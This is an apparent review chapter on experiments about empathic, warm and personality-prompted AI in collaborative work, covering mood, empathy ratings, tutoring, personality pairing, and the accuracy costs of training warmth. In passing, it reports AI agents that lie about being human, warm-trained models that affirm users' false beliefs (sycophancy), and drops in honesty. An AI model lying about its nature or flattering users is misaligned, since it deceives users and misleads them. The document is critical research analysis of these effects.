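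Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and their anxiety, frustration and distress, before and after the task. The table shows how each group differed from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations. For emotions, the figures are differences in how much people's ratings changed over the task.

| Difference from one person without AI, in SD | Two people without AI | One person with AI | Two people with AI |
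|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the proposal | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Positive emotions | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Negative emotions | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.14. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and felt at least as good. Pairs with AI were the most likely to write a proposal in the top tenth (about 15 per cent did, compared with 6 per cent of people working alone without AI). But their proposals were not clearly better on average than those of pairs without AI.

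Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a human teammate, and they attribute this to its use of ordinary language. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it compared having an AI with not having one. People may have felt better because the assistant was pleasant to talk to or because it was useful. Separating the two would have required a second assistant that gave the same help in a plainer way.

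### Whether better feelings led to better proposals

The paper does not report whether the people whose mood improved most also wrote the best proposals. The only other thing it links to emotions is how much people expected to use AI at work in future. Among people who had AI, those whose expectations rose more also reported more positive emotions (a coefficient of 0.68) and fewer negative ones (−0.58). Enjoying a tool may lead people to plan to use it, or the reverse. The link was weaker (0.30 and −0.27) among people who had no AI that day, so part of it may come from cheerful people being more optimistic about technology.

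The indirect evidence suggests that the AI improved the work mainly by supplying ideas and knowledge. The first five ideas were already better in the groups with AI, before anyone had developed a proposal. Without AI, commercial staff working alone tended to suggest commercial ideas and researchers technical ones. With AI this difference disappeared, which a better mood would not explain. Among employees who rarely worked on new products, AI raised the quality of solo work by 0.32 standard deviations, while working with an equally inexperienced colleague raised it by 0.02. Many participants took more than three quarters of the sentences in their final proposal from the AI.

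Mood may still have contributed to the gain in quality. If its effect on quality were as large as the correlation between trust and performance in human teams (.30), the 0.46 rise in positive emotions would account for about 0.14 of the 0.37 gain. But giving a colleague to someone who already had AI raised positive emotions by a further 0.18 and quality by only 0.02, although neither estimate is precise.

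People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than those working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. Perhaps they felt the ideas were not really theirs, or assumed that everyone else had the same help. Their low expectations make it less likely that they felt better because they thought their proposal was outstanding, though they could still have thought it was good. They may also have enjoyed the day because the work was easier or more interesting.

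Novelty is harder to rule out. Participants had joined a company programme to learn about generative AI, so some of the difference in mood could be disappointment among those who didn't get to use it. The researchers measured people's starting emotions after assigning them to groups, which should account for first reactions, but disappointment could have grown during the task. The groups with AI also had an hour's training in how to use it. But more than 70 per cent of participants already had access to ChatGPT at work, so it was not new to most of them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that they measured only immediate reactions. Repeating the exercise over several months would show whether the better mood lasted.

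Pleasant interactions with AI may also have made people less critical of their own ideas. Pairs without AI chose the best of their own five ideas about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time (picking at random would give 20 per cent). Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI tended to affirm people's ideas, which "may feel productive in the moment" while weakening their judgement, but they acknowledge that people may not have used the AI to choose. The final proposals were still better with AI, because the better starting ideas more than made up for the worse choices.

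### A version of GPT-4 instructed to be supportive

Sofia Sahab and colleagues tested displayed empathy directly by comparing two versions of GPT-4 in a pilot trial, published in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*. One version had no special instructions. The other, the Supportive Listener, had instructions to be empathetic and non-judgemental, use simple language and avoid pushy questions.

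The participants were 60 Afghan women with moderate to poor wellbeing, most of them students or recent graduates. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to each version and 20 to a waiting list. The women who used the AI knew they were talking to an AI. They spent an hour discussing their own problems with it, often about work, education and life under the Taliban. Afterwards they rated its empathy on two measures, each scored from −24 to 24.

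The Supportive Listener scored 12.0 for empathic response, which includes comfort, encouragement and praise, and the standard version scored 7.4, a difference of 0.76 standard deviations. Their scores for empathic understanding were almost identical (13.0 and 12.9). The instructions made the AI seem more caring but did not make it seem to understand the women better.

The second result may matter more for shared work. When Dana, the claims worker, dreads a meeting with her director, her agent could comfort her well and still misunderstand which total the director is unhappy about. We can't tell from the trial how much this matters, because the women had no task to complete with the AI and the researchers didn't measure the results of any collaboration.

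They did measure symptoms of anxiety and depression on a scale from 0 to 42. A week after the chat, the average score had fallen by 2.6 points among women who used the Supportive Listener and risen by 3.2 among those who used standard GPT-4. It did not change significantly among those on the waiting list. Sahab and colleagues suggest that the standard version may have done worse because it seemed less empathic, but they did not test this. The groups were small, and the Supportive Listener group started with the highest scores and the standard group with the lowest. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

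The two versions also differed in how much help they offered. When a woman said she was depressed, standard GPT-4 replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and pointed her to a professional or someone she trusted. The Supportive Listener also recommended a professional, but it offered to keep talking. Researchers comparing an empathic agent with a plain one need to check that both offer the same help.

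### People rate AI empathy highly but prefer a human

People may find an AI's replies empathic without wanting empathy from an AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) tested this by letting people choose between human and AI empathy.

In the first three studies, participants read about situations and imagined being in them. In one, they went to tell their father how much they cared about him and found that he had died in his sleep. For each situation they chose between two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and got a reply that really came from the source they had picked. They then rated the reply from 1 to 7 on statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for." In the first two studies, ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies and five student research assistants wrote the human ones. The third used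 AI and human replies from earlier research, which had selected the human ones for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders.

In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. They knew they would receive real replies to two of them. For each person, the researchers picked one situation where they had chosen a human and one where they had chosen AI, where possible. A stranger recruited online wrote the human reply, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI one.

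| Study | People | Share of choices for the human | AI replies rated higher by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations, repeated with students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined situations, better human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4. People's own situations | 148 | 58% | 0.26 |

The last column shows ratings of overall quality for the first study and of empathy for the others. People in studies 2 to 4 also said the AI replies made them feel more heard.

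The preference for humans was consistent but modest. In the first study, people chose the human 11.4 times out of 20 on average, compared with 10 if they had no preference. About a quarter of people in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings was much smaller when the human replies were better.

The design probably raises the ratings of both sources a little, because people rated only the replies they had asked for. Someone who chooses the AI deck for a particular situation may already be open to hearing from an AI about it. But studies that did not let people choose have also found high ratings for AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare replies to someone else's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate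 than those of trained crisis responders, and still rated AI replies above human ones when they knew who had written each. In two experiments on relationship advice, with 641 and 500 people, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that participants rated a language model's advice as better overall than human advice, and as showing more understanding and more motivation to help.

One reason people still choose humans is that they value the same words less when they think an AI wrote them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, describes this as working against the tendency to rate the AI's actual writing higher. The effect of the label also depends on the kind of empathy. In an experiment summarised by Harvard, labelling a reply as human or AI made almost no difference when the reply showed an understanding of the person's situation, but replies labelled human had a clear advantage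 when the text expressed shared feelings or care. Similarly, Georganta and Ulfert found that people thought Dawn, the new data analyst, was just as competent when she was an AI but felt less of a bond with her.

In all four of their studies, Wenger and colleagues found that people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into human ones. Critics of AI empathy assume the reverse when they argue that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes the giver effort. Wenger told Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that it was unclear whether people really perceived effort or were answering as though the AI were a person. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. A person who visibly tries hard can therefore close much of the gap with AI.

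These choices differ from the ones people face at work. Dana can't choose between an empathic human and an empathic AI each time a table goes wrong, because she is drafting the tables with the agent. Wenger suggested that AI empathy may be most useful when nobody else is available, which is closer to Dana's situation late in the evening before a deadline. All the human replies also came from strangers, and a remark from a colleague who was there last month might mean more than either kind of reply. None of the studies involved work, so they cannot show whether feeling heard by an AI helps people do their jobs better.

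### Empathic agents with a problem to solve

Few experiments vary how much empathy an AI displays and then score the result of a shared task. The ones that come closest are small, and examples from programming are especially hard to find. An empathic agent might help by keeping a frustrated person working, but it might also waste time, or give worse answers if being warm made it less accurate.

Tutoring should be a good setting to study, because a test can measure how much a student has learned. Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025) built *MathBuddy*, a mathematics tutor that estimates a student's emotions from their messages and their face on a webcam. It tries to motivate students who seem bored or upset, and challenges those who seem happy or engaged. Thirty people, aged 15 to 55, each solved one problem with the emotion feature on and another with it off, spending up to ten minutes on each.

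People generally rated the tutor higher when it responded to their emotions. Their positive facial expressions also lasted slightly longer (1.14 seconds on average, against 0.93), though the difference was barely statistically significant. Participants took six-question tests before and after the two sessions, but the paper reports no learning gain. Kar and colleagues nevertheless state that empathetic responses improve learning, when their study supports only the claim that people liked the tutoring somewhat more.

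The tutor was also often wrong about how people felt. Participants checked its guesses and said 60 per cent were right. In 43 per cent of cases where it detected a negative emotion, the person said they had felt something else. It may therefore have often encouraged people who did not need it, and a more accurate version might work better or worse.

Kar and colleagues also used software to judge the two versions' tutoring replies. With the best model, the software rated the tutor's reply above a reference answer 82 per cent of the time when the tutor took emotions into account and 59 per cent when it did not, which is the "massive 23 point" gain in the paper's abstract. But when the researchers gave the tutor longer teaching instructions, both versions scored 46 per cent. In a smaller model, information about a student's emotions lowered the score unless the instructions also explained what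 a teacher should do about them. The benefit seems to depend on turning a guess about a student's mood into a useful teaching decision. Software ratings are also a weak substitute for students' test results.

In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 30 people took a concern or problem to a chatbot. Fourteen used a version that was sensitive to emotions and 16 used one that was not. Participants then reported whether their problem had been resolved, which is closer to a task result than how they felt. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and about two thirds of all participants were satisfied. Negative emotions fell by similar amounts in both groups after the chat.

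This is weak evidence that emotional sensitivity makes no difference. The experiment had so few participants that it could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 50 per cent of problems resolved in one group and 93 per cent in the other. Participants also judged for themselves whether their problem was solved, and a sympathetic chatbot might make a poor answer seem good.

Giving an AI an empathetic tone does not always make it seem more empathic. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) compared a robot and a chatbot, each with an empathetic or a neutral tone. People rated the neutral version as slightly more empathic than the empathetic one for both the robot (25.7 versus 25.3) and the chatbot (24.8 versus 24.1). The empathetic tone also had no clear effect on the study's outcome measure, the number of hours people said they would volunteer.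 The researchers suggest that the empathetic cues may have been too subtle. Because people did not perceive more empathy, the experiment can't show how perceiving it would have affected their willingness to volunteer.

A person who plays the AI in an experiment should not know which version the participant thinks they are using. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students' attitudes to tutors, one researcher played both a "human" tutor and an "AI" tutor. For the first ten participants, the researcher used a separate account and greeting for each tutor, and so knew which one the student believed was there. From the eleventh participant on, the researcher used one account and a general greeting, and no longer knew.

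Testing whether an empathic tutor improves learning would also take many more people than the 30 who tried the mathematics tutor. A trial comparing an empathic tutor with a plain one would need about 390 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores.

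## Matching an AI agent's personality to its human partner

In most experiments on an agent's manner, everyone in a group gets the same agent. If a chatty agent helps some people and hinders others by the same amount, such an experiment will find no average effect. Bickmore and Cassell found an early hint of such differences when their virtual estate agent's small talk raised trust among extroverts but not introverts.

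Research on human teams has produced two theories about which people work well together. According to the similarity theory, people work best with partners whose personalities are like their own, because both want to work in the same way. According to the complementarity theory, they work best with partners who supply what they lack, so a disorganised person with many ideas might do well with a careful planner. Researchers usually describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness (care and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and a wish to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset).

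AI agents make the theories easier to test because a researcher can randomly assign an agent's personality, which nobody can do with a human colleague. Ju and Aral (2025) did this with 1,258 people in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*. PNAS published the paper in August 2026, after they had revised the analysis, which changed some of the findings.

### Thirty-two personalities for one agent

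In October 2024, Ju and Aral recruited people in the United States to make online display advertisements for a think tank's year-end report. Each person answered ten questions about their personality and then spent 40 minutes with a partner in a shared workspace, which showed the ad's headline, text and image beside a chat window. Everyone earned $9, and two people won $100 bonuses based on the number and quality of their ads.

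The partner was an AI agent running on GPT-4o. It had access to everything in the workspace, including a screenshot of the current image. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the model to choose one action: send a message, rewrite some of the text, select one of the think tank's images, generate a new image or wait. The agent could do everything the person could except submit an ad. The pairs made 7,266 ads, or nearly six per person.

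The software randomly prompted each agent to be high or low on each of the five traits, with equal chances, giving 32 possible personalities. The prompts described someone with the trait in detail. For example, a person could get an agent that was conscientious, disagreeable, outgoing, calm and uninterested in new ideas. Every agent had a personality prompt.

About 1,200 other people then rated the ads, shown as they would look on social media. Each rater saw 40 ads and scored the text, the image and their own likelihood of clicking from 1 to 7. Every ad received at least three ratings. In early 2025, the researchers ran 2,000 ads on the social network X, including some made by pairs of people in the other half of the experiment. They divided the ads into 400 campaigns of five and showed each campaign in a different set of postcode areas. People saw the ads almost five million times and clicked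 7,546 times.

### How to read a pairing effect

The analysis estimates 25 pairing effects for each outcome, one for every combination of a human trait and an AI trait. Each is an interaction coefficient, which measures how much the effect of the AI's trait depends on the person's trait. For example, working with a conscientious agent instead of a careless one may improve or worsen a person's ads. The coefficient for human extraversion and AI conscientiousness is that change for the most extraverted people possible minus the same change for the least extraverted.

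Suppose the conscientious agent improves the ads of the least extraverted people by 0.20 standard deviations. A coefficient of −0.39 then means that it worsens the ads of the most extraverted people by 0.19. But the coefficient would also be −0.39 if the agent made no difference to the least extraverted people and worsened the ads of the most extraverted by 0.39. The coefficient alone measures how differently the two groups respond, but it doesn't show which agent is best for either of them.

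The three largest pairing effects on quality were all negative. Few people are at either end of a trait, so the last column of the table scales each effect down to the difference between two people one standard deviation apart on that trait. For extraversion, for example, one standard deviation is about a fifth of the full range.

| Person's trait | Agent's trait | Effect on quality across the full range, in SD | Effect for people one SD apart, in SD |
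|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientious | −0.39 | −0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeable | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientious | −0.26 | −0.06 |

The effects in the last column are small. By comparison, using AI raised the quality of solo work by 0.37 standard deviations at Procter & Gamble. Most people would lose much less by working with an agent whose personality doesn't suit them than by having no agent.

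Because prompts were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the agent's prompt caused these differences. This does not show that extraversion is why people responded differently, because personality was not randomly assigned, and extraverts may also differ from other people in age, job or experience with chatbots. The personality test had only two questions per trait, and such a rough measure would tend to make real pairing effects look smaller than they are.

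### From ratings to clicks

Ju and Aral estimate that an effect of 0.39 standard deviations on quality would change an ad's click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, by about 2.7 per cent. They draw the link between ratings and clicks from the test on X. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), the university's announcement of the paper, reports that better text raised the click-through rate by about 7 per cent. If that is the gain from one standard deviation of text quality, the estimate is 0.39 × 7, or about 2.7 per cent.

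People clicked about 14 times for every 10,000 times an ad appeared, or about 1,400 times per million showings. A 2.7 per cent loss would remove about 38 of those clicks. For two people one standard deviation apart on extraversion, the expected difference is about 8 clicks per million showings.

Nobody observed the 2.7 per cent loss directly. The ads averaged fewer than four clicks each, so a loss of that size would be about a tenth of a click per ad. The figure also depends on the estimate of 7 per cent more clicks per standard deviation of text quality, which is uncertain. The October 2026 version of *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral's companion paper, uses the same X campaigns and finds that one extra point of text quality went with 3.5 per cent more clicks (margin of error about 0.7 to 6.3 per cent). The two results would match only if the ratings had a standard deviation of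 two points, which is large for a seven-point scale. They may differ because the companion paper includes ads by pairs of people.

X's software also selects who sees each ad, and it may show better-written ads to people who are more likely to click. The campaigns therefore measure the combined effect of an ad's writing and X's targeting.

### Findings that changed between versions

After the session, people filled in most of Hoegl and Gemuenden's teamwork survey. In the November 2025 version of the paper, personality pairing seemed to affect teamwork. For example, an agent prompted to be neurotic improved teamwork for agreeable people and worsened it for conscientious ones. The August 2026 version corrects for the number of tests, and no pairing effect on teamwork remains statistically significant.

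The survey covers six aspects of teamwork, so 25 pairings produce 150 tests. At the usual threshold, about seven or eight of these would look significant by chance alone. The November version reported 20, but people who rate one aspect of teamwork highly tend to rate the others highly too, so chance differences in one pairing can produce four significant results at once. Ju and Aral used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The teamwork results failed it, although it is more lenient than methods that try to prevent any false finding.

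| Finding | 2025 versions | 2026 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing effects on self-rated teamwork | 20 of 150 | None after correction |
| Better text on X went with | Cheaper clicks | More clicks |
| Better images on X went with | More clicks | No clear change in clicks |
| Extra ads per person with an AI partner instead of a human one | 60% | 50% |

The changes in the second and third rows cast some doubt on the estimate of 2.7 per cent, because an analysis of the same campaigns a year earlier seemed to link clicks to images and not to text. The main pairing results have changed less. Every version since March 2025 shows extraverts doing worse with a conscientious agent. However, all the versions use the same dataset, and nobody has repeated the experiment with new people.

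Older claims can also remain in circulation after a paper is revised. MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?*, which explains the term to managers, still reports that pairing conscientious people with conscientious AI improved teamwork.

There is no clear sign that people in the better pairings rated their teamwork higher, as they should have if a well-matched agent improved the work by making the collaboration feel better. But about 15 per cent of people did not complete the survey, and one set of ratings at the end of a session could miss a modest effect.

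### Similar or complementary

Neither similarity nor complementarity explains the results well. If similarity helped, an agent high on a trait should suit people high on the same trait. MIT Sloan lists two such pairings among the best for quality, extraverted people with extraverted AI and conscientious people with conscientious AI. But the third pairing on its list, open people with conscientious AI, looks more like complementarity.

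The largest effects fit neither theory neatly. Extraverts did worse with a careful agent, although such an agent should complement an impulsive, sociable person. Similarity hardly applies to this pairing because it combines two different traits, as do 20 of the 25 pairings. Any of these results could be explained afterwards (extraverts may find a careful agent tiresome, for example), but neither theory would have predicted that these three effects would be the largest.

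Similarity may matter more for what people like. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Eder, Lechner and Jakesch had 1,000 people interact with AI assistants with preset personalities and opinions. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy. These preferences are a poor guide to which assistant would help them most. If Dana thinks a total looks right and her agent agrees, she will probably trust the agent more, even if the total is wrong.

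### Less questioning in the worst pairings

Ju and Aral searched the chat logs to find out why some pairings did badly. In the worst pairings, the AI questioned its partner slightly less. This fits a suggestion in the November version that an agreeable agent pushes back less and so lets weaker work through. It also fits the survival-ranking task in which people improved most after working with a contrarian AI.

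The difference was slight, however, and we can't tell from the logs whether it made the ads worse. People whose ideas were weak or who barely replied may have given the agent less to question. The agent might also have asked fewer questions while it was rewriting the headline. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning some agents to question their partners more often while keeping the rest of the personality the same. If that improved the ads for everyone, telling agents to ask more questions would help more than matching personalities.

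The prompts changed the agents' behaviour only a little. On the measured behaviours, agents prompted high and low on a trait differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen agent prompted high would show more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen agent prompted low about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the prompts had no effect.

Effects as large as 0.39 are puzzling given such a small difference in behaviour. Part of the explanation is that 0.39 describes the extreme ends of a human trait. The measures may also have missed behaviour that mattered, such as how the agent edited the text or which images it chose. Some of the largest effects may be partly luck, since the largest of many estimates tend to be too high. Stronger prompts, or training methods that change a model's character more reliably, would help settle this, because clearer personalities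 should have clearer effects if personality matters.

### Whether anyone could use the pairings

MIT Sloan quotes Aral as saying that matching the right kind of personalisation to a person "maximizes performance on the task". The experiment did not test this, because it assigned personalities at random rather than trying to give people their best match. The paper describes the results more cautiously, as evidence that good pairings exist and as a source of hypotheses. Ju and Aral have a commercial interest in the answer because they co-founded Pairium AI, which develops technology to personalise AI for its users.

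The findings are hard to turn into advice for one person, because everyone has a score on all five traits. Suppose Dana is both open and neurotic. According to the list of good pairings, open people should have a conscientious agent, but neurotic people are among those who did worse with one. Choosing for her would require adding up the effects of all her scores, each with its own margin of error, and the total might easily be close to zero.

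The best agent may also depend on the task. In the November version, people high in openness made better images but worse text when paired with an agreeable agent. If a pairing can improve one part of an ad and worsen another, there is little reason to expect its effects to carry over to coding or accounting. Results also differed by country of birth. An extraverted agent was associated with better text from people born in Latin America and worse images from people born in East Asia, although all of them lived in the United States. People can be grouped in many ways, and it is hard to predict which will matter.

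The experiment also had no neutral agent for comparison. An agent that was not conscientious had been prompted to be careless, so a conscientious agent's advantage over it could come from the harm of carelessness. The experiment therefore can't show whether a matched agent beats an ordinary one, which is what a firm would want to know. That would require a new trial with three groups, one using matched agents, one using agents with randomly chosen personalities and one using a standard agent.

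The agent ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. Newer models may follow a personality prompt more closely, which could increase the effects. But they may also do such good work that their personality matters less to the result.

Finally, the researchers did not reveal what the partner was until the survey at the end, and they instructed the agent to pretend to be human and to write casually. Even so, 94.5 per cent of the people who answered the question about their partner's identity had decided that it was an AI. In 97 of the 1,258 sessions, people asked what their partner was or named a product such as ChatGPT. The agent admitted to being an AI in 37 of these, claimed to be human in 28 and dodged the question in 32.

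Most participants worked with a partner they believed was an AI, and some had caught it lying. Employees who know their agent is an AI, and perhaps chose its personality, might react differently. An agent prompted to be warm may seem insincere to someone who suspects it is hiding something.

### The same task with a human partner

The 1,258 people were part of a larger experiment that paired other participants with a human partner in the same workspace. The latest version of *Collaborating with AI Agents* covers 2,234 people across both groups.

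People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 ads each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 per person in human pairs. But a human pair made 7.6 ads in total, so a person working with an AI produced about a quarter fewer ads than two people working together. Raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on the seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The two kinds of ads did about equally well on X, and those made with AI were more similar to one another.

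Neither people nor the AI worked alone in the experiment. It therefore can't show whether people did better with the AI than they would have by themselves (augmentation), or whether the two together did better than either would have alone (synergy), which are the two standards Vaccaro and colleagues use.

People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text. They left 58 per cent of the writing to their partner, against 50 per cent in human pairs. Their messages were more often instructions, such as a request for a picture of a professional at a desk. Messages in human pairs included apologies for going to get coffee and reassurances not to worry.

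The abstract of the March 2025 version stated that people working with AI sent 23 per cent fewer social messages. That is misleading, because the figures behind it were shares of all messages, not counts. In the latest version, the share of social and emotional messages was about 19 per cent smaller when the partner was an AI. But people sent 56 per cent more messages in total, so the number of social and emotional messages probably rose by about a quarter (1.56 × 0.81 = 1.26), and people also sent many more messages about the task.

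Sociable talk was also linked to different results in human and human-AI pairs. In human pairs, a 20-percentage-point rise in the social and emotional share of a person's messages, say from 40 to 60 per cent, was associated with making 0.85 more ads. With an AI partner, the same rise was associated with no clear change in the number of ads and with slightly lower ratings, by about 0.08 points for text and 0.07 for images.

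Nobody assigned people to be sociable, so this pattern may not mean that rapport helps people work together but does not help them work with AI. Two people whose work is going well have time to joke, while someone may send an agent emotional messages because it keeps spoiling the ad's headline. In addition, a language model categorized each message separately, so it may have misread remarks that made sense only in context.

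In the three minutes after a person first sent a message praising their AI partner's work, the AI's share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher than in the three minutes before. A human partner's share did not rise after praise. People seem to have noticed what the agent did well and given it more of that work, much as the quiz players came to rely on the agents that had answered correctly. Those who left more of the writing to the AI also got better ratings for their text, though they submitted fewer ads. Again, this is only an association, and the people who delegated most may simply have been less interested in the task.

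## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write warmer replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers. The warm versions made more mistakes. Comparing a friendly agent with a plain one is hard if making a model friendlier also changes its answers.

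### How the researchers made the models warmer

The models were Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all 2024 versions. Ibrahim and colleagues drew 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 between people and ChatGPT, balancing them across types such as factual questions, technical help and requests for advice. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in this sample in a warmer style.

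The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reproduces the instructions for rewriting replies. GPT-4o had to validate people's feelings, reassure them, use "we", write "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend" and leave every factual detail unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, but a sample that small would probably miss a fault that affected one reply in a hundred.

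They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

The researchers measured warmth with software that gives a reply a higher score if it is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer, which matters because the software is a doubtful measure on its own. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and used the ratings to work out which of two replies was more empathic. The software's scores matched that order only 31 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, though empathy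 and warmth are not identical.

### How many more errors the warm models made

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers after the researchers had checked its marking against human judgements.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warm raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points after allowing for differences between models and tasks. With that rise, a model that got 12 answers in 100 wrong before the training would get about 19 wrong after it, roughly 60 per cent more.

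In an example from the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and added that they thought he had. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents supported the idea.

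The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
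| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' wrong beliefs also misled the original models, but less often. The researchers asked the same questions with and without these beliefs, so they could separate the errors the beliefs caused from those the models would have made anyway.

People at work often write messages like the one in the last row. Dana, the claims worker, might tell her agent that she has had a bad week and is fairly sure last month's total was 412. If the total was 421, she needs the agent to correct her. However, the experiment used a small set of prepared sentences, and nobody knows how often real users combine a question, a feeling and a mistake in one message.

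The paper's abstract gives a much larger effect, a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points. That cannot be the average, since no average in the table is above 12.1. The article does not state which conditions the range covers, but it probably describes the worse results for particular models, tasks and messages, which vary far more than the averages do. The press release changed the range to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase rather than a rise in percentage points, and understates the average relative rise of 60 per cent. For an ordinary question, 7.4 points is the better estimate.

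### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran four further tests.

Warm and original models scored about the same on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. For the four larger models, these results rule out a general loss of ability. They seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

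Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But the error rate was only 0.32 points lower for each extra 100 characters, so the 143-character gap accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that errors rose by 7.0 points.

In the third and most important test, the researchers retrained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that neither retraining itself nor this set of conversations caused the warm models' extra errors. It is weaker evidence that warmth caused them, because cold replies differ from warm ones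 in more than warmth, and practice at being direct may help a model answer accurately. The researchers also used a gentler training setting for cold GPT-4o than for warm GPT-4o, because the cold version's training was less stable.

Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell again, but by less and not as consistently. The largest losses were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, when users stated wrong beliefs. The problem is therefore not confined to fine-tuning and could affect any experiment that uses instructions to make an agent friendly.

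### Whether warmth or retraining did the damage

Shi and colleagues object that the *Nature* study lacked the most natural control, a model retrained on the same conversations with the chatbot's original replies unchanged. They trained three small models this way and compared them with versions trained on warm rewrites. They also trained warm versions on a third set of examples, from the same kinds of task as the tests.

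The table averages each model's change in score on three sets of questions that both studies used (trivia, misconceptions and medicine).

| Change in score, in percentage points | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, examples similar to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between casual training conversations and factual tests, not the tone.

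Shi and colleagues' result probably explains part of the loss in small models, but there are reasons not to extend it further. All three of their models are about the size of Llama-8b, the only model in the *Nature* study whose general knowledge suffered. They tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the losses in free conversation and almost none on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Training on examples similar to the tests may also have raised scores enough to hide a loss of accuracy from warmth. We can't tell whether it did, because Shi and colleagues did not train a version on the same examples without a warm tone.

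Warm training on the third set of examples did lower honesty on one test, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training that varied the tone by task changed them by −8, +20 and −6 points. Tone therefore seems to affect honesty even when a model retains its factual knowledge.

The study also provides little evidence about sycophancy. In that test, the Llama model avoided flattering the user's views only about 4 per cent of the time before retraining, so warmth could hardly make it worse. The missing experiment would retrain large models on unaltered replies and then test them in conversation with people who are upset or mistaken.

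### Training warmth without agreement

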